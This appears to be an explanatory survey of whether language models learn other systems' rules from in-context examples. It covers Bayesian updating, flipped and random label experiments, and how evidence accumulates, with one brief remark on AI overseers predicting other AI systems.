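# Whether language models can build a working model of another system from examples in context

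## What it means to model a system from examples

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern its output, and these stay fixed when people use the finished model. The model can still pick up a task from its prompt, the text that a user gives it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the model GPT-3 sees the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", though the prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities. In-context learning is this kind of change in behaviour, caused by examples in the prompt without any change to the weights.

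The examples can record how another system behaves. That system could be a classifier, a hidden program, an opponent in a game, a person, or another AI model. The language model then has to predict what the system will do next. It might infer the system's actual rule from the examples, or it might make the prediction it would have made without them. If the system is an ordinary one, both methods give the same answers.

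### A loan officer with an odd rule

Suppose a bank gives a language model the files of one loan officer. Each file holds an application (income, debts, years at the current address) and the officer's decision. The model must predict her decision on a new application. The officer is the target, the system whose behaviour someone wants to predict, and the language model is the predictor. Each file is a demonstration, meaning a situation and what the target did in it. The decision rule is whatever takes the officer from an application to a decision.

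*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the problem for the simplest kind of target, a fixed function that returns one response to each query. The predictor sees a list of queries with their responses and must work out the function. Many targets are more complicated. For example, an opponent who learns during a game has a decision rule that depends on the history, so they can make one move in round 3 and a different move from the same position in round 30.

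Most loan officers follow the conventional rule of approving people with a good income and few debts. Suppose one officer instead approves everyone who has lived at the same address for ten years and refuses everyone else, whatever they earn. A predictor that has learned from ordinary text will expect the conventional rule before it sees any of this officer's files, and that expectation is called its prior.

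### Weighing the candidate rules

An ideal predictor would not commit itself to one rule straight away. It would ask each candidate rule for a forecast and average the forecasts, giving more weight to the rules that the files support:

P(decision | application, files) = the sum, over all candidate rules, of P(decision | application, rule) × P(rule | files)

The weight of each rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

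P(rule | files) is proportional to P(rule) × P(files | rule)

P(rule) is the prior, the probability given to the rule before seeing any files. P(files | rule) is the likelihood, the probability that the officer would make exactly these decisions if she were following that rule. Each rule's weight is its prior times its likelihood, rescaled so that the weights of all the candidates add up to one. Xie, Liang and colleagues write the average as an integral over "latent concepts" that a model acquires in training. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) uses a simpler sum over separate hypotheses, and also includes a predictor that uses only the most probable hypothesis.

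When comparing only two rules, odds are easier to work with than probabilities. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one rule divided by its probability under the other. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for language models.

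Suppose the odds of the unusual rule to the conventional one start at 1 to 99, and the officer follows her own rule nine times in ten. She approves a man with a low income who has lived in the same house for twenty years. That decision has a probability of 0.9 under the unusual rule and 0.1 under the conventional one, so it multiplies the odds of the unusual rule by nine. Each further file of this kind multiplies them by nine again.

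| Such files seen | Odds, odd rule to conventional | Weight on the odd rule | Forecast that she approves the next such applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% | 80% |

After two files the ideal predictor still bets, narrowly, on a refusal. The third file turns the forecast round.

These files are strong evidence because the expected rule and the actual rule give different answers on them. A demonstration with this property is a discriminating example. The file of a well-paid applicant with no debts and fifteen years at one address is not discriminating, because both rules give her approval a probability of 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 1, so even a thousand files like hers would leave the odds at 1 to 99. The number of examples in a prompt is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence the prompt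 contains.

Xie, Liang and colleagues prove that an idealised predictor, which has perfectly learned a simple artificial training distribution, reaches the lowest possible error as examples accumulate, provided the true concept is distinguishable. This means that each example must add more information separating the true concept from every rival than the prompt's odd format takes away. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) checked that their demonstrations singled out one rule before they tested any model. They required every rule in the version space, the set of all candidate rules that fit every demonstration, to behave the same as the true one. Without such a check, a predictor might name the wrong rule only because the demonstrations didn't contain enough information to identify the right one.

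A few examples can overcome a strong prior if they discriminate between the rules. If the odd rule had started at odds of 1 to 9,999, it would have taken five files instead of three for it to become the more probable one. No number of examples can overcome a prior of exactly zero, since zero times any likelihood is still zero. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) makes this point about tasks to which training gave no probability, which inference over whole tasks cannot select directly. An agent may still manage such a task in pieces, because it need not carry out the task as one indivisible mapping.

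The calculation shows what can justifiably be inferred from the examples, and a real predictor can match that standard or fall short of it. This doesn't imply that a language model performs the calculation internally.

### Recognising a task and learning one

A predictor can make good use of the officer's files without learning anything about the officer. From a few files, it can identify the inputs as loan applications and the outputs as "approved" and "refused", then apply what it has already learned about creditworthiness. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) called this "task recognition" and distinguished it from "task learning", in which the predictor learns a new mapping from how inputs and labels are paired.

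Their formal definition also provides a test. If only recognition is at work, the prediction depends on the collection of inputs and the collection of labels, but not on which label goes with which input, so shuffling the officer's decisions among her files would not change the forecasts. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had already found something similar in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, where randomly drawn labels barely hurt the performance of a range of models. A predictor that has learned the ten-year rule, by contrast, depends entirely on how decisions are paired with files.

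*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) gives some evidence that the two abilities depend on different attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads push the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, and others turn it towards the correct label within that set.

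Pan and colleagues question their own distinction between recognition and learning. A model that appears to learn a new mapping may be matching the pattern to something in its training data, which would make learning an advanced kind of recognition. In the Bayesian picture, the difference is partly a matter of degree. The odd rule was a candidate from the start, with a weight of one in a hundred. It still makes sense to call this learning, because only the pairing of applications with decisions could have raised that weight.

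### Four achievements

"Understanding the officer" could mean predicting her next decision, stating her rule, carrying out the rule over many steps, or acting well on what one has found out. A language model can do some of these things but fail at others, although in people the abilities usually go together.

The most common split is for a model to predict new cases correctly without stating the right rule. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed models five examples of a hidden operation on short lists of numbers, then scored the stated rule and the answer to a new case separately. On lists of three numbers, Claude 3.5 stated the right rule 44% of the time and answered the new case correctly 79% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to models working from examples similar to the new case. If the rule replaces the first two numbers with the sum of the last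 two, then [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7], and a model can adjust that result slightly to get [11, 11, 7] for [3, 4, 7]. A model could likewise predict a loan decision by finding the past applicant most like the new one and copying the decision.

Liu and colleagues found the same gap between predicting labels and stating the rule, even with far more examples in the prompt. Their rules concerned objects with seven or eight attributes, of which at most four mattered, and each prompt held 100 or 200 labelled examples. Four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights predicted new labels with an accuracy between 0.67 and 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers applied the models' stated rules to the same cases, accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.63. The stated rules included nearly every attribute, and none included exactly the attributes that mattered. The same models did much better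 when the researchers gave them the correct rule, so difficulty in applying a rule does not explain the drop.

A model can also learn to state rules correctly without being able to predict correctly. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model only to state rules, it went from recovering none of them to 96%, but its direct predictions fell to chance. Training on both tasks together brought both above 95%. A test of one ability therefore cannot replace a test of the other.

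Carrying out a rule is a separate skill from knowing it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the models had nothing to infer or plan. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best performer in that experiment, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. This is partly because small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then t steps all succeed with probability p to the power t. At 99% per step, the chance of a run without errors drops below one half after 69 steps; at 99.9%, it takes 693. The models did worse than this formula predicts, because errors already in the context made further errors more likely. Models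 that reason in text before they answer largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one turn.

The ability to carry out a rule over many steps hardly matters for predicting the loan officer, whose rule takes one step, but it matters a good deal when the target learns, because the predictor has to update its model of the target after every round. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the exact update rules of such opponents, and its forecasts came within 0.001 of the correct probability at 96.3% of the scheduled points. If GPT-5.4 failed to forecast the same opponents from their moves alone, that would suggest it has trouble finding the rule, since it can evidently follow one.

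Acting on knowledge of another system takes a further step. Xie, Zhao and Wilson describe a chain from the history of play to a forecast, then to the best response, and finally to an action and its payoff. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can forecast correctly and still fail to choose the best response. In rock, paper, scissors against opponents that made the same move 100 times in a row, Llama 2 70B predicted the move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its own play fell short of the best possible score by 0.97 points a round, about as much as random play would. Playing the winning move against its own forecasts would have reduced the shortfall to 0.05 points.

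Models newer than Llama 2 show the same pattern. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, report that Gemma 2 models reasoned correctly 87% of the time when choosing among options with unknown rewards. In 64% of the cases with correct reasoning, they still took the option with the best rewards so far. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving through a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it, though three cases are too few to show how common the failure is.

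A model can also represent a system's structure in some sense but fail to use it in a second task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a grid and gave open models only a long sequence of words that moved from neighbour to neighbour. The models' internal states came to mirror the grid's layout. But the models reached only about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid when they had to infer a rule such as "move two rows down" from examples, whereas some passed 75% when the prompt spelled out the coordinates.

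### What to compare a predictor with

The loan predictor's overall accuracy, by itself, is weak evidence of whether it has learned the officer's odd rule. Suppose the odd rule and the conventional rule disagree on one application in ten, and the officer slips one time in ten. On an ordinary mix of applications, a predictor that still follows the conventional rule will be right 82% of the time. One that has fully learned the odd rule will be right 90% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible given the officer's slips. On only the applications where the rules disagree, the two predictors will score 10% and 90%.

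Any test therefore needs to score the same predictor without examples, to show how well it does from its prior alone. It also needs to allow for a predictor that solves the task itself, judging each applicant's credit and reporting its own verdict as the officer's. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) handles this by choosing test items so that the target got half of them right and half wrong. A predictor that always gives the correct answer then scores 50%. The no-examples score is still needed, because on several of the paper's datasets, predictors that had seen only a task description and the class names matched the target more than 70% of the time, so they shared many of its mistakes.

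A cruder strategy is to predict the target's most frequent action every time. If the officer approves 70% of applicants, "approved" is right 70% of the time. This strategy can be very hard to beat in games. For opponents that always played the same move, Riemer and colleagues found that a simple count of past moves was right 97.4% of the time, slightly more often than any of the language models.

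These comparisons set the minimum accuracy to beat. The Bayesian reference is the accuracy that exact or approximate Bayesian inference reaches on the same examples, and it shows how much there was to learn from them. The ideal predictor in the table still forecasts a refusal after two discriminating files, so a language model that does the same has made no mistake. A language model can exceed the reference, because the reference depends on its own prior and the language model's prior may suit the problem better. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4o began ahead of the Bayesian model on hidden programs and formal languages but stopped improving after about ten observations, while the Bayesian model kept improving.

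For the wider uses of this research, the most important case is a target that doesn't do what the predictor would expect, or what the predictor would do in its place. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. People can predict someone who shares all their beliefs and aims by asking what they would do themselves, so a correct prediction doesn't show that they understand another mind. This is why psychologists like to test theory of mind with stories about a character who has a false belief. The same problem arises, with more at stake, when one AI system oversees another. An overseer that predicts the target's behavior from its own habits will do well while the target behaves as expected, but will be wrong about the departures it was meant to catch. Poché and colleagues therefore advise testers to include more of the target's errors than a random sample would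 contain.

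## What happens when the labels in the examples are wrong

If a predictor ignores which label goes with which example, its forecasts will stay the same when the pairing is changed. Researchers have used this as a test since 2022, mostly on simple classification tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The system being modeled in these tasks is whoever or whatever supplied the labels. A language model has a strong prior here, because it has already learned what "positive" means and can usually tell praise from complaint without any examples.

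### Three ways to tamper with labels

When the labels are random, no rule connects them to the inputs in the demonstrations. If the model's predictions are worse than with correct labels, it must have been using the labels.

With flipped labels, the experimenter labels every favourable review "negative" and every hostile one "positive". These examples do follow a rule, and each one distinguishes that rule from the usual meanings of the labels, so they test whether a model will follow the new rule instead.

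With arbitrary labels, the experimenter replaces the usual words with meaningless symbols such as "foo" and "bar", so the model can succeed only by learning which symbol goes with which kind of review. Researchers who test explanations of classifiers do the same when they hide the names of the classes.

The table shows what two extreme predictors would score on a two-class task if each got 90% right under normal conditions. One relies only on its prior, and the other only on how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels.

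| Labels in the demonstrations | Accuracy from the prior alone | Accuracy from the pairing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | 50% |
| Flipped | 90% | 10% |
| Arbitrary | 50% | 90% |

Most researchers score the flipped-label test against the true labels, as the table does, so a score far below 50% means the model has learned the new rule. A score near 50% could mean that the model is guessing, or that it is following the flipped labels on half of the reviews and the ordinary meaning on the rest.

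### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations in the prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered nearly all the models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Demonstrations whose labels were all wrong still gave better results than no demonstrations. With these labels, the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, although its performance on classification fell by nearly 10%.

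Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more than correct labels. When Min and colleagues replaced the input texts with sentences from an unrelated collection, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label from the text. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels are available, and how to lay out an answer.

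Models readily pick up the set of available labels from the examples. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) showed this with six small models. Each prompt held eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. In Qwen3-8B, including a single "dog" among the eight labels raised that rate from 0% to 42%. When the labels were a mixture of five nonsense words, four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

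Liu argues that this result is inconsistent with Bayesian inference, because varied nonsense labels should give a Bayesian learner no information. That argument is weak. If all eight answers so far have come from the same five nonsense words, the ninth probably will too, regardless of what the model has learned about dogs. In one of the models, Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could still read the correct answer, "dog", from the middle layers almost every time after eight "cat" labels, but the later layers then overrode it. So the wrong labels changed the model's answer without stopping it from identifying the animal.

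### Flipped labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations and measured accuracy against the true labels. They used six two-class tasks, with 16 demonstrations of each class in the prompt. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with every label flipped, so in the second case it followed the flipped labels on more than three quarters of the test items. The accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat and often did not drop below chance even when every label was wrong.

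Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the usual meaning of a label emerges with size. Their evidence is mixed. The accuracy of the GPT-3 models, including the largest with 175 billion weights, fell only to about chance, and the researchers counted all of them as "small" because they behaved alike, which makes the claim partly circular. OpenAI also had not published the size of text-davinci-002. Google's PaLM models give a better comparison because all three, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, had the same training data and procedure. They showed the same trend, with accuracy as low as 31% when all the labels were flipped.

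Larger models also did better with arbitrary labels. For example, when the labels were "foo" and "bar", the two smaller PaLM models scored around chance at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while the largest scored well above chance. Larger models gained more from each additional demonstration. Some tasks were easier, and even small models could beat chance on film reviews with few demonstrations.

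Training a model to follow instructions had opposite effects on the two tests. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with this training, did better than the original on arbitrary labels, by 9.6 points for the smallest model, but no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance on flipped labels. The training seems to have made the models better at learning new labels but also more reliant on the usual meanings of familiar ones. This is relevant to current models because nearly all the models people use have had this kind of training.

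### Why these results do not conflict

Two differences between the experiments may help explain why random labels barely matter while flipped labels can reverse a model's answers. First, a random label in a two-class task is right half of the time, so random labels correspond to the point in Wei and colleagues' experiment where they had flipped half of the labels. Second, the studies tested different models. Five of the six that Min and colleagues tested had at most 13 billion weights, and the sixth was the GPT-3 model that could not follow flipped labels either.

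A predictor can also stay accurate when the labels are random, even if it makes careful use of them. Suppose the ideal predictor from the loan example has three candidate rules for film reviews. It initially assigns a probability of 99% to the labels having their ordinary meaning, just under 1% to their being coin tosses, and one in a million to their meaning being flipped. As before, a labeller who follows a rule makes a mistake one time in ten.

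Now show it 16 random labels, of which eight happen to match the ordinary meaning. Their probability under the ordinary rule is 0.9⁸ × 0.1⁸. It is exactly the same under the flipped rule, so the odds between those two rules do not move. Under the coin-toss rule the probability is 0.5¹⁶, about 3,500 times higher. The predictor ends up 97% sure that the labels are coin tosses, and its forecast that a favourable review will carry the label "positive" drops from 90% to 51%. But "positive" is still the likelier answer, so a test that looks only at the top answer will find no change at all. (By chance, some draws contain more wrong labels than right ones. At least 12 of the 16 would have to be wrong for the flipped rule to overtake the ordinary one, and that happens in about 4% of draws.)

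Flipped labels affect the same predictor very differently. It began by giving the flipped rule one chance in a million, but after 32 flipped labels, the number in Wei and colleagues' prompts, it would be almost certain of that rule. The small models that kept using the labels' ordinary meaning either had a much stronger prior against the flipped rule or were poor at learning from the demonstrations. Random labels cannot be used to test for poor learning, because they contain no new rule to learn.

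Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct label, varying the number of demonstrations from none to as many as the prompt could hold. Random labels lowered this measure of confidence for LLaMA-2 70B on all nine of their tasks. On film reviews the drop was 0.51, which in natural logarithms means that the correct label typically got about 40% less probability. Accuracy was less sensitive, and among the Falcon models, which they also tested on film reviews, only the one with 40 billion weights had a sizeable fall in accuracy.

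Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect:

- They did not measure probabilities.
- They used 16 demonstrations, and the harm from random labels grows with the number.
- Only one of their models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more strongly. Pan and colleagues, who drew the distinction between recognising a task and learning one, also observed this.
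- On some tasks the models may have been close to guessing anyway, so bad labels had little accuracy to take away.

None of this disputes Min and colleagues' measurements. It does undermine their conclusion that models make little use of the pairing.

Recognition still plays a part. In a few cases random labels improved a model's probabilities compared with no demonstrations, which Kossen and colleagues attribute to the model recognising the task. To rule out recognition as the full explanation, they built a task from private messages between two of the paper's authors, and the model had to identify who wrote each one. No model could have learned the two writing styles in training. The LLaMA-2 models did significantly better than guessing, and performance improved with more examples and larger models. The models may well have already known what identifying an author involves, but they could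 have learned which style went with which name only from the pairing of messages and names in the examples.

The same researchers got less encouraging results with flipped labels. Performance improved for a while and then levelled off. Extra instructions helped, but none that they tried produced the desired behaviour. They also changed the labelling rule partway through a prompt and found that demonstrations near the end had more influence than earlier ones. An ideal learner would weigh all demonstrations of a fixed rule equally, but favouring recent ones is sensible if the target's rule can change. This tendency could therefore help a predictor with some targets and hurt it with others.

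### An override rate that had to be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports the most sweeping negative result. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight classification tasks, with one to eight demonstrations in each prompt. Its main measure, the "semantic override rate", was exactly zero in every condition. Krishna Kumar concluded that a few demonstrations cannot override the meaning of labels in models of this size.

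The zero tells us nothing about the models, because it follows from the definition:

override rate = P(answer = true label, and answer = flipped label)

To be scored correct on a favourable review, a model would have to answer "positive" and "negative" at once. It would therefore score zero whether it followed the flipped labels perfectly or ignored them. Tasks with three or four classes have the same problem, because the study's relabelling gives every class a different name. The abstract describes the measure as correctness under flipped meanings, which would have been sensible, but the formula doesn't measure that.

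Krishna Kumar also reports how often the answers agree with the flipped labels. With eight demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct agreed with them 52.6% of the time on SST-2 and 51.6% on IMDB, two collections of film reviews. Without demonstrations, the model got 90.4% and 92.4% of the true labels right, so it would have agreed with the flipped ones about 10% and 8% of the time. Eight demonstrations therefore changed more than four answers in ten.

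On a two-class task, agreement with the flipped labels is simply 100% minus accuracy on the true ones. The published accuracies therefore give the figures for all eight models on SST-2:

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
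| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 23.9% | 28.3% | 32.0% | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16.0% | 20.8% | 26.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |

Every model followed the flipped labels more often with eight demonstrations than with one, and most were still changing fast when the experiment ended. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, followed the flipped labels on well over half of the reviews. It did so more often than the Instruct version on four of the five two-class tasks, which fits the difference between PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Model size explained little within this range, since the largest model ranked sixth of eight.

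The prompts also made it unnecessarily hard for models to follow the flipped labels. Each prompt opened with an instruction to act as a sentiment classifier and label the review as positive or negative, even when the labels were flipped. A model that kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels was therefore following the instruction. Wei and colleagues used a bare template of inputs and outputs, so no such instruction conflicted with their demonstrations.

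Krishna Kumar describes the models' answers as incoherent, and the results on tasks with more than two classes partly support this. In one of these tasks, the model sorts news articles into four topics, and the flipped demonstrations labeled each article with the next topic in a cycle. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the shifted topic 20.8% of the time. About a third of its answers matched neither. Eight demonstrations include only about two examples of each topic, which may have been too few for the model to learn the cycle.

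On a task about duplicate questions, the flipped demonstrations even raised accuracy measured against the true labels, from 40.6% without demonstrations to 71.6%. The model apparently used them to work out the task and how to answer, but ignored which label each one had. Min and colleagues had found the same kind of benefit with labels that were always wrong.

### Longer prompts and worked reasoning

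Eight demonstrations are few by current standards. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts with hundreds of examples or more. One of its tests flipped the labels on sentences about finance, each of which was positive, negative or neutral. Krishna Kumar cites the paper as evidence that smaller models struggle to override the labels' usual meanings even with hundreds of examples, while Liu cites it as evidence that many examples can overcome a model's biases. The two readings are compatible if the outcome depends on the model.

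Bigelow and colleagues ran the same kind of test and found that their model came to use the flipped labels. It needed substantially more demonstrations to do this than to adopt a persona, but their formula for how many examples such a shift takes also worked here. A model that still uses the ordinary meaning after eight flipped labels may therefore be partway through a change that a longer prompt would complete.

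*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a change of this kind in a model with 8 billion weights. Each demonstration included step-by-step reasoning before the answer, known as a chain of thought. In one task the model had to work out whether a coin was still heads up after several people had each turned it over or left it alone. The researchers kept the reasoning correct but reversed the final "yes" or "no". Accuracy hardly changed with four or five such demonstrations, but it fell sharply as the number grew towards 40. The researchers describe the result as systematic flipping of the answers.

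This result is a fair challenge to the claim that small models cannot learn flipped labels, but the demonstrations made the reversal easy to see. Each one showed the full reasoning to the right answer and then gave the opposite. When a film review has a flipped label, the model has to judge the review correctly itself before it can notice that the label is wrong.

Two other tasks, arithmetic problems and questions about dates, help to separate learning a rule from losing confidence. For these tasks, the researchers replaced the right answers with random ones, so there was no reversed rule to find. Accuracy fell more gradually, though it had dropped by nearly half after 40 demonstrations. In the coin task, they also corrupted the reasoning but left the answers correct, and accuracy stayed fairly stable.

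### Other architectures and fine-tuning

Nearly all of the models discussed so far are transformers, which can look back at every earlier word in the prompt when they produce the next one. A state-space model instead reads the prompt in order and keeps a running summary of limited size, so a demonstration can influence the answer only through what the summary retains. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids, all with between 1 and 1.5 billion weights.

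The seven models received up to 32 demonstrations with flipped labels, and the flipped label counted as the right answer. All of them did better than they had without demonstrations. The transformers improved most as the number of demonstrations grew, but the learning curves had a similar shape in every design. Mamba2 and Zamba2 had gained almost nothing from correct labels on the same tasks, so their ability to learn from demonstrations became clear only when the labels were flipped.

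These gains don't show that models of this size fully adopt a flipped rule. Without demonstrations, a model uses the ordinary meaning of the labels, so it scores very low when the flipped label counts as correct. Anything that weakens its confidence in the ordinary meaning will raise that score towards chance, even if it learns nothing about the new rule. Wang, Tse and Zhu also varied the proportion of correct labels and found that it made a large difference on tasks such as judging sentiment. That contradicts the result from Min and colleagues, who mostly tested larger models, so a model's size cannot be the only thing that determines how much it uses labels.

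*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is not in-context learning, but it shows what a model could have learned from the same examples. In the flipped task, the model had to read a list of steps and turns and answer "no" if they led back to the starting point and "yes" if they didn't. Gemma-2 27B did very poorly when the examples appeared only in the prompt, and much better after fine-tuning on them. The best method combined the two by training on prompts that contained examples. Adding a sentence to explain that all answers were reversed improved the fine-tuned models' results further.

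The difficulty of the puzzle may partly explain why a model with 27 billion weights did not do better from the prompt alone. A model can recognize that an answer is reversed only if it can find the correct one. If a model solves the ordinary puzzle 90% of the time, each flipped demonstration multiplies the odds of the flipped rule by nine. At 65%, each one multiplies them by 0.65/0.35, or a little under two. Raising the odds ten-thousandfold then takes 15 demonstrations instead of five.

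### Images, and the models of 2026

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, repeated the random-label test on models that take images as well as text, using questions about simple drawn shapes. They shuffled the labels of 32 demonstrations. The largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, fell from 81.1% with no demonstrations to 57.5%, and the smallest, with 2 billion weights, went from 63.7% to 63.4%. The large model did much worse with bad labels than with no demonstrations, whereas in Min and colleagues' experiments bad labels were still better than no demonstrations. The large model must therefore have been using the labels, while by the same test the small model made almost no use of them.

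The main experiment kept the labels correct but used edited photographs, such as a peacock with three legs or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Models were asked how many legs the animal had or what shape the sign was. Without demonstrations, they often gave the usual answer instead of the visible one. For Qwen3-VL 235B, 16 demonstrations raised accuracy by 27.2 points on the edited pictures but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on the edited pictures and lost 1.6 on the others. If the demonstrations had only taught the models how to format an answer, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of picture.

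Demonstrations helped even when the question began by stating how many legs such an animal typically has. In that case, 16 demonstrations raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs from 28.9% to 51.0%. They had much less effect where the model lacked the underlying skill. When it had to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, with no misleading expectation, demonstrations did not reliably help, and for some numbers they made the answers worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can get a model to use an ability it already has, such as looking at the legs and counting them, but do not reliably strengthen a weak ability.

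Following flipped labels is harder than this, because the model has to use a familiar word for its opposite. In the edited pictures, "three" still means three, and the model has to override only an expectation about peacocks. Many targets that behave unexpectedly are more like the peacock. The loan officer who cares only about how long people have lived at one address still means "approved" when she writes it, so a predictor could do badly with flipped labels and still learn her rule.

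Flipped-label tests on the strongest language models of 2026 seem to be very rare. The 2026 experiments discussed here used open models, and neither Liu nor Wang and colleagues tested flipped labels. Older results give conflicting hints about what such a test would find. Larger models have generally followed flipped labels more readily, and current models can take far more demonstrations than 2023 models could. But training to follow instructions made the PaLM models more likely to use the labels' usual meanings, and it is not known whether the much heavier training models now receive has the same effect.

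## How belief shifts as examples accumulate

Researchers need a theory of how much each further example counts to predict how many flipped labels or loan files a model needs before it changes its forecasts. Many have based theirs on Bayes' theorem. Some use the theorem only to describe how the forecasts change. Others hold that training leaves a model with something like a list of candidate rules, and that reading a prompt changes how much weight each rule gets.

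### Where the candidate rules could come from

The ideal predictor of the loan officer began with a set of candidate rules and a probability for each. Xie and colleagues explain how a language model could acquire such a set from ordinary text. They suppose that every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography, which governs which words tend to follow others. To predict the next word well, a model must infer the concept from the words so far, so training improves its ability to do this. A prompt that lists people with their nationalities is similar enough to fragments of biographies that the same ability works there.

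As with the loan files, the weight of rival concepts relative to the true one falls exponentially as examples that favour the true concept accumulate.

Xie and colleagues tested this on an artificial language with five concepts, training small networks from scratch on 1,000 documents. The networks' accuracy improved when the prompt had more examples or longer ones. It did not improve for networks trained on text with only one concept, or on a random sequence containing every possible transition between words. The networks therefore seem to have learned how to learn from a prompt because they had several concepts to tell apart.

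The networks also failed on prompts built from concepts that were absent from training. The theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that the prompt's concept appeared in the training text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theory does not prove that models perform Bayesian inference on arbitrary prompts in natural language.

### A formula for the switch

Bigelow and colleagues reduced the account to a choice between two candidates, a target concept and its opposite, and wrote down how the choice should depend on the number of examples, N:

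log-odds of the target concept = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means even odds and a negative number means the target concept is less likely than not. The prior term b is the log-odds before any examples. γ sets how much evidence an example carries, and α sets how quickly that amount shrinks as examples accumulate. Converting log-odds back into a probability gives an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

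The loan officer's files followed this formula with α equal to zero. The prior odds of 1 to 99 give a b of −4.6, and each discriminating file added 2.2, the logarithm of nine. For two fixed rules and independent examples, Bayes' theorem always gives an α of zero, because the tenth example is worth as much as the first. Bigelow and colleagues allowed α to be larger because earlier studies of language models had found that the models gain less from each further example.

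The two candidates are evenly matched when N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). With invented values of −6 for the prior term b and 1 for γ, the switch comes at 6 examples if α is 0 and at 36 if α is 0.5.

| Examples | Probability of the target concept, α = 0 | Probability of the target concept, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 12% | 2% |
| 6 | 50% | 3% |
| 9 | 95% | 5% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 12% |
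| 36 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 88% |
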